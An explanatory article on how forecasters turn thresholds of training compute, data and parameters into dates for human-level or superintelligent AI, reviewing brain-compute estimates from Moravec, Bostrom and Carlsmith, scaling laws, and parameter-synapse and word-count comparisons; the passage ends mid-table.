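# Compute, data and parameter thresholds for human-level and superintelligent AI, and how far they count as evidence

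## How a quantity of compute, data or parameters becomes a forecast

Compute-based forecasting is a way to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability, such as matching people across most cognitive work. It starts from the resources used to build an AI model, chiefly computation, which the field calls compute. The others are the data the model learns from and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. All three have grown quickly for years, and models built with more of them have generally performed better, so forecasters ask how much a given level of ability would require.

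A threshold is the quantity of compute, data or parameters that someone believes is sufficient for a named level of AI. To turn it into a forecast, the forecaster measures how much of the resource the largest current models use and how fast that amount is growing, then extrapolates to the year when it reaches the threshold. The threshold depends on a mapping, which is a claim that a given quantity of the resource corresponds to a given ability. Most of the disagreement in this field is about the mapping.

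### The crossing date

Suppose the largest training run today uses an amount C of computation, and the amount multiplies by g every year. After t years it will be C × gᵗ. Set that equal to the threshold T, solve for t, and the result is:

years to crossing = log(T / C) / log(g)

With base-10 logarithms, the numerator is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) still to cover, and the denominator is the number covered each year.

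Suppose the largest training run to date took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, runs grow fourfold a year, and an expert believes that 10²⁹ operations would produce human-level AI. That threshold is 1,000 times the size of the largest run, so at fourfold growth runs would reach it in about five years. An outsider could check the first two inputs against hardware records and past training runs, but the third is the expert's guess. A reader who sees only the forecast of five years can't tell that it depends on a guess.

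Real values for the measured inputs come largely from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and training. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their day, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Fivefold growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. If a threshold is 1,000 times current compute, reaching it takes five years at fourfold growth and just under four at sixfold, so the uncertainty in the growth rate changes the forecast date by about a year. A tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by about 1.4 years at the central rate, and proposed thresholds differ by much more than tenfold.

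The measured inputs are also uncertain. Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the record had kept to the trend of fivefold growth a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ by July 2026. Grok 4 may have been above the trend, a developer may not have disclosed a larger run, or growth may have slowed, and it is hard to know from outside. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, notes that key inputs are often proprietary or difficult to verify.

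A forecast also assumes that compute will keep growing at its past rate. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year while chip performance per dollar improves by 49%. Together these would increase compute about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth in training compute, so most of that growth has come from higher spending. Meanwhile, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, if runs last longer or use a larger share of the total, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI nonetheless expects the trends to continue through 2030. If they do, the largest models of that year could have roughly 3,000 times the training compute of today's, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

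### Totals, speeds and the cost of running a model

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and a computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. A hypothetical data centre that runs at 10²⁰ FLOP/s for 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months, performs 10²⁷ FLOP.

A total number of operations is easy to confuse with a number of operations per second. Specialists do it too, as when Sarma and colleagues describe training compute in a footnote as a count of operations per second. The mistake matters most when the threshold is based on the brain, because estimates of the brain's computation are rates. To compare a rate with a training run, a forecaster has to choose a length of time to multiply it by, and the total will be very different for a week, a childhood or the whole of evolution.

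Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same rule, running the finished model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so a thousand-token answer from this model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. This is a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but every answer of that length requires it again.

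Most thresholds refer to training compute alone, which is no longer a harmless simplification. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can also get better results from a model by spending compute while it is in use, for instance by letting it work through a problem at length before it answers. Two systems with identical training compute may therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

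### Effective compute

Developers also learn to get more out of the same computation. If a new training method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to match what an older method achieved with 10²⁶, researchers call the ratio, ten, the compute-equivalent gain. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gain since a chosen base year. This is roughly the compute that the base year's methods would have needed to produce an equally good model.

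To use effective compute in the crossing formula, a forecaster replaces the yearly growth factor with growth in raw compute multiplied by growth in efficiency. The threshold must then also be stated in terms of the base year's methods. Efficiency growth is far less certain than growth in raw compute. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers efficiency from benchmark results, training compute and release dates, gives a central estimate of about sixfold a year, but its estimates range from one (no progress) to fifty depending on the family of models. If raw compute grows fivefold a year and the gap is 1,000-fold, the crossing comes in 4.3 years with no efficiency gain, two years with a sixfold yearly gain, and fifteen months with a fiftyfold one.

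A deeper difficulty is that the gain may not be a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, swapped out its improved components, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict equally well. Together, the components they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten.

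Gundlach and colleagues next compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it displaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By their reconstruction, the change of design and a better split of compute between model size and data account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured in orders of magnitude, and both give larger gains at larger scale. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for big models are extrapolations. If the pattern holds, a quantity of effective compute means little without the baseline method and the scale at which the gain was measured. Gundlach and colleagues even say that progress can look exponential against one baseline and be zero against another.

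### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are the best evidence that increasing compute has a predictable effect. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how this loss falls regularly as model size, data and compute increase. The relation is a power law, which forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in a resource therefore removes about the same percentage of the loss, excluding the part that no model could remove because text is never fully predictable.

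Developers use scaling laws to estimate how a large model will perform before paying to train it, which has little to do with forecasting human-level AI. They train a series of small, cheap models, fit a curve to the results, and extrapolate to a much larger one. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) explains how to do this on a limited budget. Weng sees the core of the subject as how to divide a given amount of compute between a bigger model and more data.

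Early studies disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most of it should go into bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that size and data should grow together, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Later work traced the 2020 result to causes such as the small size of the test models and the way Kaplan's team counted parameters. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) survey such discrepancies and warn that the choice of equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each change the resulting scaling law.

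The regularity also holds only under narrow conditions. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes a pretrained model as a compressed approximation of its data, and limits the clear law to the relation between parameters, a fixed distribution of data, and loss on more data of the same kind. The curve changes when the data changes. Loss on web pages and loss on computer code are on different scales, so a given value on one has no fixed meaning on the other.

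So a forecaster can predict, with some confidence, the loss that a training run of a given size will reach. Scaling laws don't specify the loss at which a model could do an accountant's job, so the forecaster has to get that figure from another source. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* that loss can predict a model's average error rate over a set of benchmark tasks. But a benchmark average is still not a measure of general ability, and Sarma and colleagues call the relationship between such measurable quantities and general intelligence unclear.

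### Different targets under similar names

The capability at the other end of the mapping is no better defined. "Human-level AI" usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They give two definitions of a related term, "high-level machine intelligence". One requires machines to outperform humans at every task, while the other requires only that they "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A machine could meet the second definition years before the first.

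Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition concerns effects, a system could meet it while remaining worse than people at many things, and a system that matched people at everything could fail to meet it if nobody used it. Superintelligence, a higher standard still, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

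The choice of target can matter more than anything in the compute trend. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Part of the gap comes from the wording of the questions, and part from the difference between a capability existing in one laboratory and the economy having absorbed it.

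A forecaster who puts human-level AI at 10²⁸ FLOP may agree entirely with one who puts superintelligence at 10³², because the two thresholds are for different levels of capability. Two forecasters who both name 10³⁰ FLOP may also have different systems in mind. Comparing thresholds therefore requires knowing what each is a threshold for and whether it refers to raw or effective compute.

### From a quantity to an ability

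Arithmetic alone cannot justify inferring a level of ability from a quantity of compute, data or parameters. Sarma and colleagues observe that input levels do not uniquely determine capability, and they describe the best-known version of this inference, from compute equal to the brain's to general intelligence, as "assumed rather than demonstrated".

In one case, compute and capability can both be measured. A capability index is a single score for a model's ability, fitted to its results on many benchmarks. On Epoch AI's index, the best models gained 6 points a year until September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived. The best reasoning models have since gained 14 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew about fivefold a year throughout. A mapping fitted to the earlier models would therefore have given about 9 points for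 each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the later trend works out at 20.

That mapping could at least be corrected as new scores came in. Epoch AI sets the index's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and no point on it marks human level. A forecaster who wants to place a human on a scale of compute needs another reference point, and the oldest candidate is the human brain.

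## Estimates of the brain's computing speed, from Moravec to Carlsmith

Most early attempts to measure human computing power started from the brain's speed. A brain handles sights, sounds and decisions as they arrive, so forecasters asked how many operations per second a computer would need to keep up. The answer describes the hardware needed to run a program as capable as a person, but not how to create that program.

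### Moravec's retina calculation

The classic estimate comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he based it on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers could already imitate its work.

About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. Each covers a small patch of the image and signals an edge or a movement there. Moravec took the retina to process about ten images a second, and he knew from robotics that a vision program needed around 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. A program that did the retina's work would therefore need:

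1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The whole brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times the size of the retina. Multiplying the retina's estimated speed by that factor gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the mismatch hardly matters because estimates of the brain's speed differ by factors of thousands.

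The total comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. Moravec thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons achieves together, so his hardware figure depends on the assumption that such programs can be written.

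In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg objected to the scaling step because the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Sandberg thought it wrong to compare their volumes and preferred to count neurons, of which the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. From this, Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. In fact, a multiplier smaller than Moravec's lowers the estimate, to between 10¹² and 10¹³. But Sandberg's separate estimate, based on the connections between groups of cortical neurons, came to 10¹⁶.

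Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because evolution can build two small neurons with the resources needed for one large one. He granted that his figure could be too high or too low, because the retina might do more or less computing per unit of volume than the rest of the brain.

Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's speed at chess was equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess, which would explain why the two were about equally matched. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency. He could have made much the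 same argument if Deep Blue had needed a third of the brain's speed, or a three-hundredth, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

### When the hardware would be cheap enough

To get a date, Moravec asked when $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS. In 1990 it bought about 1 MIPS, so the amount of computing it bought had to double between 26 and 27 times. That would take until about 2017 at one doubling a year, which he took to be the pace of the late 1990s, or until about 2030 at one every eighteen months, the pace of the 1980s. He predicted that suitable machines would arrive in the 2020s and that home computers would have enough power to match a brain before 2030.

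The fastest experimental supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to exceed the brain's computing speed within a decade. He didn't expect human-level AI to follow, because nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person could do. He thought AI research had to wait until ordinary researchers could afford that much computing power.

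He supported this with a history of the field. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI budgets shrank, and researchers moved from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations costing $10,000. So the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS at both the start and the end of the period. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

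Moravec had made an earlier forecast in a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He put the gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of one million and argued that electronics could close it in ten years.

The economist Robin Hanson asked whose computers determined the pace of AI progress. If it depended on the typical researcher's machine, he argued, a government could accelerate AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model in which a workstation has 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million, and the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would each have enough power in year 20. Ten researchers with a $10-million-a-year supercomputer each would have enough in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary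 trial and error in that time. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in such extreme cases, but maintained that under 1998 conditions computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

On this account, cheap hardware lets many people search for the right programs, but doesn't produce intelligence by itself. The date of human-level AI therefore depends on how long the search takes as well as on when it can start.

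### Counting signals between neurons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower bound. To get an upper bound, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted the signals that pass through synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹², about six doublings short of Moravec's figure and sixteen short of the upper bound. Assuming a doubling time of twelve to eighteen months, Bostrom estimated that supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for exclusive use of such machines.

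Bostrom estimated the software separately. He proposed building a network with the brain's learning rules and initial structure, giving it cameras and microphones, and letting it learn as a child does. This would be hopeless if the adult brain's abilities depended on a vast amount of inborn wiring, but Bostrom gave evidence that they don't. For example, when experimenters rerouted visual signals to the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, that region became sensitive to visual features. He guessed that neuroscientists would know enough about the basic principles by 2012, about fifteen years away, and called this "a wild guess". He expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, since faster chips would speed up the machines and the machines could help design better chips. In a 2008 postscript, he clarified that he had only outlined the case for an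 early arrival, and that he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability below 50%.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar range in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Carlsmith (2020) reviews his derivations in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One starts from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. The simulation needed about 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron, which comes to 10¹⁵ for a whole brain. Another, based on a program that imitates how people locate sounds, gives 10¹⁴. For a simulation detailed enough to reproduce an individual's personality, Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second by 1,000 calculations each to get an upper bound of 10¹⁹.

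Estimates that count synaptic signals are less independent than one might expect from their number, because they all assume that such signals are the right thing to count. If that assumption is wrong, all of the estimates are wrong. Carlsmith lists nine simple ones published between 1989 and 2017, with results from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, and finds that most of the variation comes from different figures for synapse counts and firing rates.

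### How much biology to include

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the project of copying a brain into software by simulating its parts. They estimated the computing speed needed to simulate a brain at several levels of detail. The table gives the levels that Carlsmith cites.

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons, treated as groups | 10¹⁵ |
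| Individual neurons and their pulses | 10¹⁸ |
| The metabolome, the small molecules involved in cell chemistry | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The list spans 28 orders of magnitude. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, participants seemed to agree that the necessary level lay between individual neurons and the metabolome. The estimates for those two levels still differ by a factor of ten million, a gap that would take 23 years to close if computers doubled in speed every year. Carlsmith regards the figures as very rough and adds that the workshop's participants were hardly a random sample.

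Adding detail to a model of the brain raises the speed needed to run it, but a machine doesn't necessarily need that detail to match what the brain can do. Carlsmith illustrates this with Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that imitating it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is 200,000 times the chip's actual speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

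A simulation can also leave out too much, and then it won't work at any speed. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, and a shortage of FLOP/s can hardly be the reason.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough study is by Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He asked what speed would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task that a brain can.

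An estimate of how much computing power is enough to match the brain doesn't establish how much is necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge available for study is an old one. Counting its bricks may show that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design could use far fewer. For the same reason, he doesn't claim that any number of FLOP/s is "equivalent" to the brain.

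**The mechanistic method** adds up the computation needed to model the brain's working parts. Carlsmith begins with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. The simplest model adds the strength of the synapse to the state of the receiving neuron, which takes one FLOP. More complicated behaviour at the synapse could take up to 100 FLOP per signal, so the full range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

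Modelling when each neuron fires also takes computation. A very simple model needs about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic biophysical one, needs about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, that is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Learning changes the strength of synapses, but many of the changes are slow, and common learning rules need only a few operations per update, so Carlsmith fits learning into the same range. He also considers the brain's other forms of signalling, including hormone-like chemicals, electric fields and the non-neuronal cells called glia. He judges that they wouldn't add much, because most are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary signals between neurons.

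Carlsmith's low firing rate explains much of the difference between his estimate and older ones. Bostrom assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse. Carlsmith relies partly on a 2003 study of the brain's energy use, which calculated that an average of 1.8 pulses per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Repeating Bostrom's multiplication with Carlsmith's rates gives about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ instead of 10¹⁷.

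The range could still be too low. If a model has to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a signal arrives, it needs at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A neuron's branches may also do complicated processing of their own. When researchers trained an artificial network to reproduce a detailed model of one cortical neuron, the network needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which would mean 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. However, large groups of neurons often seem to represent the same few quantities, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable, and a computer could save computation by dropping the redundancy. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger overall.

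**The functional method**, which Moravec used, takes the computing a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith repeated the retina calculation with newer models. By then, neuroscientists had catalogued many more things that the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light, and had trained neural networks to predict the signals of its output cells. Carlsmith estimated that two of these networks use about 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, where Moravec had allowed 1,000. Scaled to the whole brain, these figures imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, because the networks may be much larger than necessary and because predicting a cell's exact signals is a different job from detecting edges.

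Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex, using an image classifier that needs 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. To scale this up, he guessed what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes to the same task and how much larger the classifier would have to be to match human vision. He calls these guesses "very made-up" and suggests that the first may be like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. They give a range of 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

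**The limit method** uses physics to look for an upper limit on the brain's computing speed. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, so a computer using the same power could perform at most about 10²¹ of them per second.

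The brain's maximum rate of erasing information is a ceiling on the FLOP/s required only if the brain's operations resemble FLOP, and they may not. In principle, a system can do complicated computations while erasing very little information. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted nevertheless thought that matching the brain would take fewer FLOP/s than this maximum, probably by orders of magnitude.

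**The communication method** infers the brain's computing speed from how fast it moves information. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how often signals cross the brain's connections and compared that rate with the same measure in existing computers. If brains have the same ratio of communication to computation as those computers, they perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith describes this method only briefly and did not vet it.

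Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. He gives the most weight to the mechanistic range. These are one investigator's subjective probabilities, and he warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

### Hardware without the program

By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than double Moravec's figure for the brain. In a postscript added to his paper that month, Bostrom wrote that he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a single V100 chip offered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for around $10,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached 4 × 10¹⁷, above the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Neither machine had anything like human-level ability. The AI theorist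 Eliezer Yudkowsky later used this gap between computing speed and ability in a broader attack on AI forecasts based on biology.

Some researchers had expected this. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed in the early 1970s that existing computers were fast enough and that the field instead lacked a handful of theoretical breakthroughs. Hanson raised a related doubt in 1998. He argued that Moravec's examples of progress that kept pace with hardware came from chess, vision and speech, which many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need so much computing. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, and faster machines might do little to help with those.

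Carlsmith writes that even if his best guesses are right, they do not imply that AI as capable as the brain will come soon. A computer would also need enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its processors busy, and someone would have to create the software, which he says "may be very hard".

This history counts less against Moravec than against the cruder view that speed alone is enough. He predicted that supercomputers would pass the brain in the 2000s without producing human-level AI, and he tied his forecast of human-level AI to $1,000 machines in the 2020s. That part has held up fairly well. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the price of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would fall from the V100's $10,000 to $1,000 in just under six years, by about 2026. AI systems that converse, write software and do much other cognitive work arrived in the same decade. But Moravec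 was forecasting a humanlike robot, and he expected machines to match humans last in movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction.

Moravec's roughly correct date is only weak evidence that 10¹⁴ was the right number. When computing power doubles every twelve to eighteen months, a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the predicted date by only three to five years. Moravec could have started from 10¹³ or 10¹⁵ and still predicted human-level hardware around the 2020s. The date is better evidence for his idea that AI would advance once many researchers had a great deal of cheap computing.

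The machines they used also did far more computing than it takes to run at the brain's speed. The earlier example, a language model with 100 billion parameters, needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s to write 50 tokens a second, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range. At that speed, its training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 19,000 years. Moravec had foreseen this division between training a model and running it. He imagined that large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, would learn from big collections of examples and then pass the finished programs to every robot. But he didn't estimate how much computation the learning would take. Carlsmith left that question to his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who used his figures for the brain's speed to estimate the computation needed for training.

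## Comparing parameters with synapses and training text with a childhood

Some forecasters also compare the number of parameters in a model with the number of synapses in a human brain. Others compare the amount of text a model trains on with the number of words a child hears. Both comparisons are easier to grasp than a figure in FLOP/s, and both seem to imply that a model should match a person once it has as many parameters as a brain has synapses, or has trained on as many words as a person has heard.

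### One parameter for each synapse

Most parameters in an artificial neural network are weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. A synapse's strength plays a similar part in the brain. If each synapse stores about as much as one weight, a network the size of a brain needs 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion parameters. That is at least 570 times the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

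A rumour about GPT-4 made the lower figure famous. In August 2021 the chip company Cerebras announced a system that could support models of up to 120 trillion parameters. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, called such networks "brain-scale" (VentureBeat, 2021), and Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models With Cerebras CS-2* compared the number with the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Feldman, whose company sold the hardware that models of this size would need, also spoke to Wired for *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* (2021). He said he had learned from talking to OpenAI that its next model, GPT-4, would have about 100 trillion parameters and was several years away.

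A newsletter writer who helped spread the claim later described how it spread in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*. In September 2021 the writer published an article whose headline stated the figure as fact, and it drew 100,000 views. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied the figure soon afterwards at an online meetup, but he asked the audience not to repeat what he said, and the writer didn't publish a correction until April 2022. ChatGPT's release that November brought the rumour a much larger audience. Two charts comparing GPT-3 with an enormous GPT-4 drew five million views in total. A January 2023 post, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, promised that GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy". Altman called the figure "complete bullshit", according to Futurism.

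OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size. The best public clue came a year later, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, referred in a keynote to a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) noted that many people took this to be GPT-4. If they were right, the rumoured figure of 100 trillion was about 55 times too high.

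### Hinton's opposite conclusion

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took AI's hundredfold shortage of connections as a sign that it was already ahead in one respect, whereas people who shared the charts took it as a measure of how far AI had to go. In an interview that Fortune (2023) summarised, he put the technology behind ChatGPT at 500 billion to a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in the brain, and said that GPT-4 nevertheless knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He told the television interviewer Scott Pelley, in an exchange that Digital Scholarship transcribed, that this suggests chatbots have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

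Hinton is surely right that no person can recall as many facts as GPT-4. But people also use their synapses to see, walk, recognise faces and remember their own lives, and nobody knows what share of them holds the kind of knowledge a chatbot can be tested on. GPT-4 also trained on far more text than anyone could read. A model could store more knowledge per connection than a brain does and still learn less from each sentence. Because Hinton's comparison leaves out the amount of training data, it can't separate how compactly a model stores knowledge from how efficiently it learns.

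### How much a parameter count can tell

Two DeepMind models provide the clearest evidence against ranking models by parameter count. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5% against Gopher's 60%. A forecaster who went by parameters alone would have ranked Gopher higher because it has four times as many, so parameter count can mislead even when no model is being compared with a brain.

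In many recent models it isn't obvious which parameters to count. A mixture-of-experts model (the "MoE" in Huang's "GPT-MoE") contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The total parameter count limits how much the model can store, while the number of parameters active for each token determines how much computation that token takes. The leading developers seldom publish either number, so outsiders guess. In a December 2026 discussion under *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models might have about 450 billion active parameters, down from an earlier guess of 650 billion, and assumed eightfold sparsity. If that means eight parameters in total for each active one, the total would be 3.6 trillion. 10¹⁴ is about 28 times that total and more than 200 times the active count.

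The total parameter count is probably the better match for a synapse count, since most synapses are also idle at any given moment. At the rates Carlsmith used, an average synapse receives a signal no more than about once a second. But even the total can mislead, because artificial networks can reuse parameters in ways brains can't. An image-recognition program can apply one small set of weights to every part of a picture, whereas the visual cortex needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field.

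One synapse may not be equivalent to one parameter. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained an artificial neural network to imitate one simulated cortical neuron. The figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s that Carlsmith considered is based on this network. The network needed five to eight layers to be accurate, but a single hidden layer was enough when they removed NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron. These receptors make the effect of a signal depend on what is happening nearby on the same branch of the neuron, so one number per synapse doesn't fully describe what the neuron computes.

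The experiment ran in only one direction, so it doesn't show that the brain is equivalent to far more than 10¹⁴ parameters. Nobody tested how many biological neurons it would take to imitate a small artificial network, and that number might also be large. Much of the detail in a neuron may be incidental, as it was in Carlsmith's example of the V100 chip. And if large groups of neurons represent the same few quantities, as Carlsmith thought likely, many synapses may together be equivalent to a single parameter. The 10¹⁴ figure assumes exactly one parameter per synapse, but the ratio could be well above or well below one.

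### Words heard and tokens read

The data comparison at least starts from things researchers can count. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated upper and lower limits on the language a person takes in. For the upper limit, the people around a child produce at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five, and a 20-year-old who also reads two or three books a week may have reached 400 million. For the lower limit, a child in a home with little talk gets nearer 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by five and roughly 30 million by 20.

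The table divides the training data of three language models by Frank's two figures for a 20-year-old. It counts each token as one word, which makes little difference at this scale. The figure for GPT-3 also comes from Frank. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how much training data has grown since GPT-3.

| Model | Training tokens | Multiple of a well-read 20-year-old | Multiple of a 20-year-old who heard little |
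|---|---|---|---|
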